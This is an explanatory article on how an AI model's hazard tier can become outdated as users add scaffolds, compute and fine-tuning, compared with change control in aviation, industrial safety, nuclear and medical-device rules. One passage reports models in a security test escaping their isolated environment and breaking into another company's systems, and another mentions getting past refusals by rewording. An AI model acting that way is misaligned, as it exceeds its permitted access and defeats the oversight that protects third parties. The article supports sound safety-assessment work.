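# How an AI model's hazard tier can become outdated after release

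## What a hazard tier assumes about a model

A hazard tier grades how much harm an artificial intelligence (AI) model could enable or cause. It determines how much testing the model needs and what safeguards its developer must put in place. Developers usually assign the tier shortly before release, based on tests of the model at that time. People then use the model for months or years, often with better tools and more computing power than the testers had, so the same model may be able to do more than anyone assessed.

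This has happened, on a modest scale, to the language model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI released it on 5 August 2025 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, run and change its weights (the billions of numbers set by training, also called parameters). OpenAI reported in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the default model stayed below the company's "High" threshold in all three areas it tracks: biological and chemical capability, cyber capability and AI self-improvement. Two months later, in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used the same weights to reach a gold-medal score at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. They had the model write up to 5,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped the programs that behaved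 identically, and had the model compare the groups to choose the 50 submissions per problem that the contest allows. The score rose from 332 out of 600 with 50 candidates to 447 with 5,000.

A year later, in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite the software around gpt-oss-120b. Claude Opus 5 is an Anthropic model that did not exist when OpenAI did its grading. The rewrite raised gpt-oss-120b's first-attempt success rate from 27.95% to 38.66% on LawBench, where the model predicts the criminal charges in a case.

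These results concern programming contests and criminal charges, which are not hazards, and they don't put gpt-oss-120b over the High threshold. But both teams used the weights that OpenAI had graded, and both got better results from them than a plain run gives. If the results had been more worrying, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the model. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it can't add protections to weights it has released or revoke access to them.

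### Grading a function and grading a capability

Safety engineering has an older, similar grade called the integrity level. It sets how rigorously engineers must design and check a function, based on the harm or risk that the function's failure would bring. For the electronics that fire a car's airbag, engineers ask how badly people could be hurt if the airbag fired at the wrong moment, how often the car is in a situation where that would matter, and whether the driver could still keep control. They can answer because the electronics have one job and do it in a car on a road. If the manufacturer later changes the design, it carries out a change impact analysis, a documented study of what the change affects and which safety work to repeat.

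A general-purpose model can draft a letter or look for flaws in a bank's software, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. Developers therefore grade the model's capabilities and then decide which safeguards those capabilities call for. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggests, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. This assumption takes the place of the known setting that the airbag engineers can rely on. A hazard tier also mostly concerns the harm done when a model succeeds at a task, rather than the harm done when a function fails, which is what an integrity level covers.

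The relevant capability is effective capability, which is what a model can do with the prompts, tools, software, computation and further training that its users can bring to it. Testers try to measure this through elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. They may prompt it carefully, connect it to tools, build software around it, allow it longer runs or train it lightly. The elicitation gap is the difference between what an assessment drew out of the model and what others can later draw out of it.

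A model's test score depends partly on how the model was tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim describes only a testing configuration unless it explains how the capability was elicited. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats capability as a curve over the computation spent on each task. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), one recent model had an 80% chance of finishing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance of finishing tasks that take about four hours. AISI adds that falling prices per token put larger budgets within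 more people's reach, so effective capability can rise without any new technical advance.

Developers know that users will add tools and other software to a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' written safety policies, quotes one that commits to testing with the "tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. A tier based on such tests holds only as long as the tools stay roughly as good as they were on the day of the test. The paper gave the policy 25% for its account of how it factors in later enhancements.

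### Six ways to get more from a released model

A modification is a change to the model's weights or to the system around it, not a better way of using it unchanged. Because elicitation is defined by its aim, a modification can also be elicitation, as when a tester trains a model lightly to find its limits. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, alters the weights. A scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Adding one does not alter the weights. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues include in the scaffold the rules for what the model keeps in memory, when it calls on other models and how it picks among several answers.

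The table lists the main routes. "Hosted" means users reach the model through the provider's servers, and "private" means they run downloaded weights on their own machines.

| Route | Do the weights change? | Who can do it | Can the provider see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | No | Any user | Hosted: yes, in the requests. Private: no |
| More attempts or longer reasoning | No | Anyone who can pay for the computation | Hosted: yes, as usage, unless the user spreads it over several accounts. Private: no |
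| Tools and permissions | No | Anyone who connects the model to other software or accounts | Hosted: partly; the provider sees the model's calls to a tool, but often not their effects. Private: no |
| Scaffolds | No | Any programmer, or another AI model | Hosted: partly; the provider sees single requests, but not the program that sends them. Private: no |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Anyone who holds the weights; customers, if the provider sells fine-tuning | Hosted: yes. Private: no |
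| The provider's own updates | Sometimes | The provider | Yes, though private users can keep the old version |

Of the ways to improve a model after release, prompting takes the fewest resources and is the hardest to foresee. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that having it reason step by step could significantly raise its performance. Written guidance can have a similar effect on current models. In *CyberFactory* (2026), the open-weight model GLM 5.2 solved 46.5% of a set of security tasks in 15 minutes each when it had a written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities. Without the procedure, it solved 43.3% in an hour each, although this figure comes from a single round of tests.

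Users can make gpt-oss-120b reason for longer by changing a keyword in the instructions. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, OpenAI measured a score of 50.4% at the low reasoning setting and 92.5% at the high one. Adding tools while keeping reasoning at low raised the score to 72.9%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that inference compute budgets above the usual published ones still improved results noticeably in hard mathematics and cyber tasks, but far less in health questions and software engineering.

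The routes also depend on one another. When Samadi and colleagues picked their submissions at random from the 5,000 candidates, they scored 300, less than their full method achieved with 50 candidates. The extra attempts helped only when combined with software that could find the good ones.

A new scaffold can let a model do things it couldn't do before. Kim and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, a question that depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold used the question as its second search query and failed to find the producer's page in all 128 runs. The rewritten scaffold searched for the name that the first search had turned up, found the page in 125 runs and gave the right answer in 122. On LawBench, the new scaffold made gpt-oss-120b more reliable but didn't help it solve more cases. Given 64 attempts at each case, the model solved 60% of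 them at least once with the old scaffold and 59% with the new one. How much such a gain in reliability should matter to a tier depends on the harm. Reliability matters more to someone with a single chance than to an attacker probing software for flaws, who can often fail dozens of times and try again.

Some scaffold results reflect the test as much as the model. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had stronger models build scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and raised its average on four tests of social reasoning from 0.49 to 0.91. Most of the gain came from moving unstable reasoning into ordinary program code, and one of the four tests could be reduced to rules. The stronger models also had sample questions with answers to practise on, which someone planning a crime may lack. Gundlach and colleagues found that the same scaffold could help some models and hinder others. An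 evaluator who tries one scaffold therefore learns rather little about the most a model can do.

Fine-tuning is the only route that always changes the weights. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that even after fine-tuning, a better score doesn't show whether training created a capability or only made an existing one more reliable. The answer matters little for the tier, since an attacker can use either, but it affects how the result is explained and therefore what a developer should do next.

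### Four explanations for an alarming result

Suppose a model graded as low-risk appears in an alarming demonstration a year later. The model may have improved, the first test may have missed something, a safeguard may have failed, or the world may have become more exposed, and each of these explanations calls for a different response.

In *CyberFactory*, specialised training raised a version of the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 from 29.6% to 58.1% on the security benchmark CyberGym, with the same scaffold, tools and time limit. The new version needs its own tier. The original's tier may also have to change, because a model's effective capability includes what users can add to it, and anyone who can download Qwen 3.5 and afford similar training can now get the same result.

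If the first test missed a capability the model already had, the tier was wrong from the start. This can happen when a model refuses tasks. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hard challenges in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The testers noticed that it sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting the task, and thought this might have contributed to the score. A test can also miss a capability because its token limit is too low. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an illustrative example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a difference that could move it over a risk threshold. Runs with the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so expense is a weak reason to avoid them.

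An improvement can be hard to distinguish from a missed capability, but a workable test is whether the original assessors could have done the same thing at the time. OpenAI could have sampled 5,000 programs per problem in August 2025, since the technique was already well known, but it could not have asked Claude Opus 5 to rewrite the scaffold. By that test, the olympiad result belongs to the elicitation gap and the LawBench result is an improvement. Either kind of result can change a tier, though only a missed capability reflects on the quality of the original assessment.

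A model does not become more capable when a safeguard fails. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a run of Cybench in which Anthropic's model Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. The study attributes the 0% score to a policy filter and does not treat it as evidence of inability. If somebody found a wording that got past the refusals, the score might jump even though the model's capability had not changed. The developer would then have to repair the protection that the tier requires, but the tier itself should stay the same unless it was based on the 0% score.

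A single incident can be evidence about both a model's safeguards and its capabilities. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in the process. The failed isolation was a safeguard failure, but how the models escaped is also evidence of capability, and could justify a higher tier if the earlier assessment had not foreseen it.

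Exposure can grow while the model and its safeguards stay the same. CSIS stresses that danger depends on who is using a model and which obstacles they still face. In one study it cites, people without expertise who used an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing multi-stage work. Materials and skilled handling were still obstacles, and so is the screening of orders by DNA synthesis companies. If that screening lapsed, someone with the same protocol would be closer to obtaining a pathogen. Whether the model's tier should then rise depends on how its developer wrote the threshold. The tier would not change if the threshold is a score on a written test, but it could rise with no change in test results if the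 threshold is an outcome, such as enabling a novice to produce a dangerous virus.

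## How certified software, nuclear plants and medical devices handle changes

Owners keep changing aircraft, power plants and medical devices for decades after regulators approve them. Standards in aviation and industrial control describe how to work out which parts of the earlier safety work a change has invalidated. The US rules for nuclear plants and medical devices set out when the owner may make a change on its own judgement and when it needs permission first.

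### Changing aircraft software

Makers of airliner software generally follow DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA issued in December 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. Engineers assign the software one of the standard's five "software levels" according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft, and the level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet.

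| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, with a significant loss of safety margin | 62 |
| D | Minor, such as a little more work for the crew | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The objectives also get harder to meet at the higher levels. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change its outcome by itself.

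For software already in use on aircraft, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) has the manufacturer start by reviewing the software's service record. If the software has caused safety problems, or has open problem reports that could matter in the new installation, the manufacturer has to plan how to resolve them. The manufacturer then checks that the software's level is high enough for the intended use, and after that does a change impact analysis.

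According to the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), the analysis should start with a description of the released version that the change will build on, the problems the change is meant to fix and any new functions. The description should also cover changes around the code, such as a new processor, a new version of a development tool, or configuration data that switches on a dormant function. It should also include any change to the software level.

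The next step is to trace what the change affects. The most detailed account of this step is in the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), an order to the agency's certification staff that the FAA replaced in 2018. Under that order, manufacturers followed a change from the requirements through the design and code to the tests. They also checked memory, timing, the flow of data and control between components, and the partitions that stop a fault in one program from spreading to another, so a component could count as affected even if nobody had edited it. The FAA (2003) gave examples of side effects large enough to cause concern: less than 5% of memory left spare, less than 10% of processing time left spare, or more than half of the test-coverage analysis to redo.

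After completing the trace, the engineers return to the hazard analysis and check whether any known hazard has changed, any failure now belongs in a worse category, or any safety margin has shrunk. The 2003 order also mentions pilots' workload and the information pilots use to make decisions in flight. The trade association AIA (2022) writes that new certification rules also require anyone assessing a change to an aircraft design to consider cybersecurity.

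Finally, the manufacturer decides which work to repeat. Under the 2003 order, changed components went through full verification again. Unchanged but affected components needed tests of their functions and their connections to other components, but their internal structure did not always need to be re-examined. Everything else kept its approval. The manufacturer also classed the change as major or minor, which determined how closely the FAA reviewed it. The FAA did not allow this classification to be based on the number of lines of code changed, because a small edit can be more dangerous than a large one. A typical minor change was an adjustment to how strongly a control responds, within a range that earlier tests had covered.

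### When the level itself is reopened

Unmodified software can usually keep its original approval when it is installed in a new aircraft, unless people will use it in a significantly different way. The FAA gave the example of an air data computer, which works out speed and altitude from air pressure. The FAA had approved it for piston-engined aircraft flying below 14,500 feet, and somebody now wants to install it in a corporate jet that flies at 50,000 feet. The computer's maker has to show that the unchanged software is good enough for the jet.

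When the new use requires a higher level than the old software has, the manufacturer must do what the standard calls upgrading the development baseline. The manufacturer reviews the plans, requirements, code and tests and produces the additional evidence the higher level requires.

A regulator can also change its mind about how much old evidence is worth. DO-178A, the 1985 edition of the standard, had only three software levels, so the FAA needed a table to convert them to the newer levels. In 2003 the FAA automatically accepted level 2 software from that edition for levels C, D and E. By 2017 it also accepted the same software for level B, although the software had not improved.

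### Changes under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the circuit that shuts down an overheating boiler. Its four safety integrity levels run from 1, the least strict, to 4, the strictest, which is the reverse of the aviation letters. For a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the probability that the function fails when it is needed. The range is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at level 1 and becomes ten times stricter with each level, reaching between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at level 4. Nobody can measure the failure rate of new software that precisely, so for software the level mainly determines which design and testing methods developers should use.

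Under the 2010 edition, work on a change may start only after an authorised request that states the change, the reason for it and the hazards it may affect. The standard's examples of reasons include faults found in service, new legislation, and a change in the equipment that the system controls or in how people use it. The engineers then carry out an impact analysis, with enough hazard and risk analysis to identify the earliest stage of development that the change affects. They return to that stage and redo the ones that follow. For a coding slip, they may return to the code, but if the change introduces a new hazard, they must redo the hazard analysis and everything that depends on it.

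The amount of retesting depends on the level. At every level, the standard highly recommends re-verifying the changed software module. From level 2 up, it also highly recommends re-verifying modules that the change affects indirectly, and at levels 3 and 4, revalidating the complete system.

### A display that comes to command a valve

A program's safety integrity level can rise while its code stays the same. In a hypothetical chemical plant, a program reads the pressure in a tank and displays it in the control room. A separate pressure switch opens a vent valve if the pressure gets too high. If the display is wrong, the operator may be confused, but the switch still protects the tank, so the display has no safety integrity level. Years later the switch wears out. Instead of replacing it, the engineers connect the display's output to the valve, so that the valve opens when the displayed pressure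 passes a limit.

Comparing the old and new code would show no difference, so the description of the change has to cover the new connection and the loss of the switch.

Tracing the signal then reveals two behaviors of the program that had not mattered before. It refreshes its output every five seconds, and when it loses contact with the sensor, it keeps showing the last good reading beside a warning symbol. An operator would see the symbol, but the valve receives only the number, so it would stay shut while the pressure rose.

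The old hazard analysis no longer holds, because a wrong reading can now burst the tank. To find the new level, the engineers compare how often the tank would burst without protection with how often they can tolerate it. Suppose the pressure gets too high once in 10 years, and the company will accept a burst no more than once in 5,000 years:

required probability of failure = (1/5,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.002

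The protection must fail no more than 2 times in 1,000, which puts it in level 2. That limit covers the whole chain of sensor, program and valve, so the program can account for only some of those failures. The engineers now have to write safety requirements for a program that never had any, decide what it should do when the sensor fails, test it by the methods for level 2 and validate the chain as a whole. They may well conclude that using a new pressure switch instead would cost less than this work.

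The level could rise again without any new wiring. If the plant started making a different product and the pressure got too high once a year, the permitted probability would fall to 0.0002, which is level 3. IEC 61508 levels depend on how often the danger arises as well as how bad it is, so a change in the surroundings alone can make a level outdated.

The same thing could happen on an aircraft if a level D display came to command a valve whose failure would be hazardous. The software would need to move up to level B, but much of the evidence for that level would be missing because nobody had to produce it. The FAA explained in 2003, when the previous edition, DO-178B, was in force, that level D includes no objectives for verifying the source code. Years of trouble-free service would help only in part, because the software was working as a display then.

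A language model can end up in the same position as the display when a company stops having staff read the model's drafts and connects it directly to a payment system.

### Eight questions for a US nuclear plant

An aircraft maker's impact analysis helps to decide how closely the FAA looks at a change. For nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts the decision in a single rule, 10 CFR 50.59. It starts from the plant's final safety analysis report, the document that describes the plant and shows how it would cope with accidents. An operator may change the plant or its procedures without asking the NRC if the change does not touch the technical specifications in its licence and if the answer to all of the following questions is no. The questions paraphrase the text in force in July 2026, as given in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online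 edition of its regulations. Would the change:

1. make an accident that the report covers more than minimally more frequent?
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely?
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse?
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the report?
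6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material?
8. depart from the methods of calculation behind the safety analysis?

If any answer is yes, the operator needs a licence amendment before it makes the change. If every answer is no, it must still keep a written record of its reasons. It also sends the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months, so the regulator may first hear of a change long after the operator has made it.

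The rule also covers "tests and experiments", which include any use of equipment outside the limits that the plant's design assumed, even if nobody alters the equipment. Running an unaltered pump harder than the safety report allows would count as a test, unlike connecting the display to the valve, which would be a change.

Question 8 concerns the analysis rather than the plant. Without it, an operator could make a risk look smaller by calculating it differently. An operator may still change part of an accepted method if the results are essentially the same or more conservative. In most places, AI developers face no comparable check when they replace one dangerous-capability test with another.

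The words "more than minimal" date from 1999. Before then, a change needed approval if it altered the technical specifications or raised an "unreviewed safety question" (Federal Register, 1999). That phrase covered any possible increase in the probability of an accident, however slight, so operators could need permission for changes of no practical importance. The present wording avoids this, but small increases in risk can add up. Each new change is compared with the safety report as updated for earlier changes, and the rule sets no limit on the total of many minimal increases. Question 7 partly addresses this, because operators need the NRC's approval to change the design limits for the barriers.

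The rule may soon become looser. In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (July 2026), the NRC proposed letting operators use numerical risk estimates to show that a change passes questions 1 and 2. Operators could also change methods that now need review under question 8, provided they run an acceptable programme for checking their models and estimating the uncertainty. *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) quotes the agency describing this as a shift towards "licensee-led evaluations". The public had until 31 August to comment. The proposal is part of a wider revision that a presidential order started in May 2025, and the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives a deadline of 18 months for final rules. In late October 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale,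 2026) reported that the first major reactor rule finalised under the order was a different one, on reusing test data from government reactor projects.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time it significantly modifies a medical device, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. Software in these devices often changes too fast for this case-by-case approval, for example when its maker keeps improving it by retraining it on more data.

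Medical device manufacturers can use a predetermined change control plan to get the FDA's agreement to changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and submits the plan with its first application to sell the device. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) calls such changes "pre-authorized". The FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in April 2023, a final version in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* notes a separate draft from August 2024 that covers plans for devices without AI.

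Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarizes the three parts of a plan as the planned modifications, the methods for making and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. The table shows an example of each part for an invented program that flags possible strokes on brain scans.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer should set out | In the stroke program |
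|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, precisely enough that someone can test it | Retrain the program to read scans from two more makes of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand | Keep the test scans out of the training data, and release the new version only if it misses no more strokes than the old one |
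| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and how the changes affect one another and the device as a whole | Retraining could make results worse on the old scanners, so test those again too |

If the retrained program misses its pass mark, the manufacturer should not release it. The plan must also keep the device within its intended use, so it could not turn the stroke program into a brain tumour detector. The ordinary rules apply to changes outside the plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission.

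The impact assessment covers the combined effect of all the planned changes, which guards against the kind of drift that the nuclear rule allows. But a plan works only for changes that the manufacturer can foresee in some detail, whereas the eight nuclear questions apply even to changes nobody had foreseen when the plant got its licence. The EU AI Act also allows for changes planned in advance.

### What these rules need that a released model lacks

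All of these rules depend on an owner the regulator can find. The nuclear rule applies to the holder of the operating licence, even after the reactor has permanently shut down. The FDA deals with the manufacturer. Aviation rules also cover software that an aircraft's user may modify. Under the 2003 order, the user took responsibility for the modified part and had to use approved tools and procedures. If the user altered anything outside that part, the FAA could withdraw the type certificate, which is the approval of the aircraft's design.

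Somebody who fine-tunes a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b has no certificate that can be revoked. A hosted model has an identifiable owner who can restrict or withdraw it, but the owner controls only part of what determines the model's effective capability, since customers add their own scaffolds and tools.

The rules also depend on a controlled configuration, meaning a record of what the regulator approved and what has changed since. The FAA expects people to be able to verify the part number of aircraft software loaded in the field. A nuclear operator keeps an updated safety report. The provider of a hosted model can keep a similar record of the weights, its own instructions to the model and its safeguards. But no one keeps a record of all the scaffolds that customers have built, or of how many altered copies of an open-weight model exist.

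Even with a perfect record of the model, the nuclear questions would be hard to apply, because most of them compare a change with accidents and malfunctions already in the safety report. Engineers have spent decades studying the limited number of ways a reactor can go wrong. No comparable list exists for a general-purpose model, so its developer could rarely answer no with confidence to question 5, on new types of accident.

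These procedures start only when someone knowingly decides to make a change, which is the hardest of their conditions to meet. An IEC 61508 modification begins with an authorised request, and the nuclear rule applies before the operator carries out a "proposed change, test, or experiment". OpenAI had not proposed any change when Samadi and colleagues reached their gold-medal score with gpt-oss-120b, so it would have had nothing to assess under any of these procedures.

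Safety engineers do consider new uses of old equipment, as the air data computer, the nuclear rule on tests and the reasons for modification in IEC 61508 show. These safeguards work because the person who starts the new use has a duty to assess it, or works for someone who does. For example, a plant's own engineers connect the display to the valve. An AI developer may instead learn of the equivalent step from a research paper or an incident, and then has to assess a change that other people have already made.

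Only the provider's own updates to a hosted model meet all three conditions. The provider owns the model, knows which version it is replacing and chooses when to release the new one. It could carry out a change impact analysis today, and for routine retraining it could write something close to an FDA plan.

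## A survey of improvements made after training

A developer can try to estimate how large future improvements will be, even though it can't carry out a change impact analysis on them until someone makes them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic attempt in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They collected published results on post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after its main training run at a small fraction of that run's cost. Many earlier papers had studied single techniques, but few had compared them.

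The survey covers five types of enhancement:

- **Tools:** teaching a model to use a web browser, a calculator or other software.
- **Prompting:** changing the text the model receives, for example by adding solved examples or asking it to reason step by step.
- **Scaffolding:** building scaffolds, some of which pass information between copies of the model.
- **Solution choice:** having the model produce several answers and then picking one.
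- **Data:** producing more or better material for fine-tuning.

The types overlap, since many scaffolds also generate several answers and choose among them.

### Converting a gain into training computation

A rise of 10 percentage points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a rise of 10 points on a test of general knowledge. Models trained with more computation tend to do better on most tests, so Davidson and colleagues used training computation as a common unit. (Anthropic has used a related unit, effective compute, in its rules for re-testing models.) They define the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement in four steps:

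1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C and measure its score, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its score, p′, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model would need to score p′ without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A value of 5 means that the enhancement improved the test score as much as using five times the training computation would have. The definition assumes that training is efficient, so that C is the least computation that could have produced the score p.

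Step 3 is the hard one because researchers have rarely trained a model that scores exactly p′, so the survey could often give only a minimum. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and training Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10^22, roughly 20 times less, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Toolformer had a translation tool but did not translate significantly better, so its gain in translation was about 1.

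For another technique, the survey had enough data for an estimate instead of a minimum. One way to solve mathematics problems is to have a model write many solutions and have a second model, the verifier, choose the best. Early verifiers learned only from whether the final answer was right, which rewarded bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. A later verifier learned from people's judgements of every step, and this raised the score by about 8 percentage points. With the older kind of verifier, a model trained with about 200 times more computation had scored 72% instead of 52%, a difference of 20 points. Davidson and colleagues assumed that multiplying the computation by a given factor always adds the same number of points:

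compute-equivalent gain = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

By the same rule, the first 4 points are equivalent to multiplying the computation by 200^(4/20), or about 2.9, and the next 4 points multiply it by 2.9 again.

### Large gains at low cost

The table gives six of the survey's results. It expresses extra training as a share of the original training run's computation, and running cost as a multiple of the cost without the enhancement.

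| Technique | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Above 20 on three kinds of test | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | Above 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Scaffolding | Above 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
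| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Solution choice | Above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Step-by-step verifier, compared with the older kind | Solution choice | About 8 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Data | Above 67 on two hard benchmarks, about 5 on two easier ones | About 10% | Unchanged |

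Most of the gains in the survey were above 5 and some were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4. On that estimate, 1% is $500,000, and the 0.01% that was enough for some techniques is $5,000. Both shares are far below the EU guidance's threshold for modified models, which is one third. The figures leave out labour, which can be substantial. The step-by-step verifier needed people to label 800,000 steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

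High running costs discourage a company that answers millions of requests, but they matter much less to someone who needs one success. LATS has a model try five actions at each of up to eight stages, with two model calls per action, which can raise the cost to 80 times that of a single answer. That is still tiny compared with the cost of training a better model.

None of the benchmarks in the table measures a hazard, but the survey describes one project that connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. The system looked up procedures, wrote the code to control the hardware and synthesised several substances. A narrow enhancement can still matter to a hazard tier if it applies to a dangerous field.

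### How far to trust the figures

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on comparisons other researchers had chosen to publish. Those researchers may have favoured the tests on which their techniques did best. Some comparisons also mix the enhancement with other differences. Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different model families, so part of the gap between them may not be due to tools. The figure for LATS compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and relies on outside estimates of how much computation OpenAI used for each.

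The survey's estimate of the gain from step-by-step prompting depends heavily on the models and tests used. The first estimate, a gain of about 9 on several tests, came from Google's PaLM models. The largest of these had too little training for its size, which made extra computation look less useful than it was and prompting look more useful by comparison. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with other models and got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests, though these tests also involved less mathematics. The calculation failed on the eighth test because the larger of the two models used for the estimate had scored worse than the smaller one. It gave a gain of 0.05, which would mean that the prompting did serious harm, although the prompting had raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

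Developers can't assume that an enhancement tested on one model will improve a newer, larger one by the same amount. Step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more. But *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) tested a method in which a model corrects its attempts before voting on an answer, and found that smaller models improved most per unit of computation.

A developer also cannot multiply the gains of several techniques together to estimate their combined effect. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fine-tuning on cleaned papers had a gain of about 5, and adding a majority vote among many answers raised it only to 6. On a harder mathematics benchmark, the same method of calculation gave 1,700 for fine-tuning alone and 1.2 million for the two together. Davidson and colleagues regard some of these numbers as implausibly high, and a very large figure can mean only that more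 training does little for that test. They suspect that combined techniques bring diminishing returns, but they had too few studies to check.

The measure is undefined when a model can't do the task without a scaffold. A language model alone cannot play Minecraft or operate a laboratory robot, however long it is trained, so there is no C′ to estimate. This is a problem for hazard tiers, because a scaffold that makes a new kind of task possible may be the most worrying enhancement. The survey also gives no figure for several scaffolds because it lacked usable data. Taken together, its estimates support the conclusion that cheap techniques can bring improvements that would otherwise need roughly 10 to 100 times more training computation.

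### Reasoning models and longer thinking

Developers have since turned step-by-step reasoning from a prompting trick into a stage of training. OpenAI's o1, the first of these "reasoning models", learned to work through problems at length before answering. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from this change. It fitted a curve of test scores against training computation for OpenAI's GPT models, used the curve to estimate how much computation would match o1's score, and divided that by the computation used to train GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The gain was about 9 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Across the models and tests it tried, Epoch AI estimated a gain of around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. It thinks the reasoning training added less than 20% to the original computation.

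Epoch AI also tried to separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking by comparing two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two effects were roughly equal, so a tenfold total gain would come from two gains of about threefold multiplied together. This assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic had not confirmed. The gain also depends on how long the model may think, so the tenfold figure applies to a particular token budget. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed practically no improvement, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken.

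Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best models' scores on its combined index rose by about 8 points per year before April 2024 and about 15 points per year afterwards. The change came at about the time reasoning models appeared. This is weak evidence for how much post-training contributed, because developers were changing other things too.

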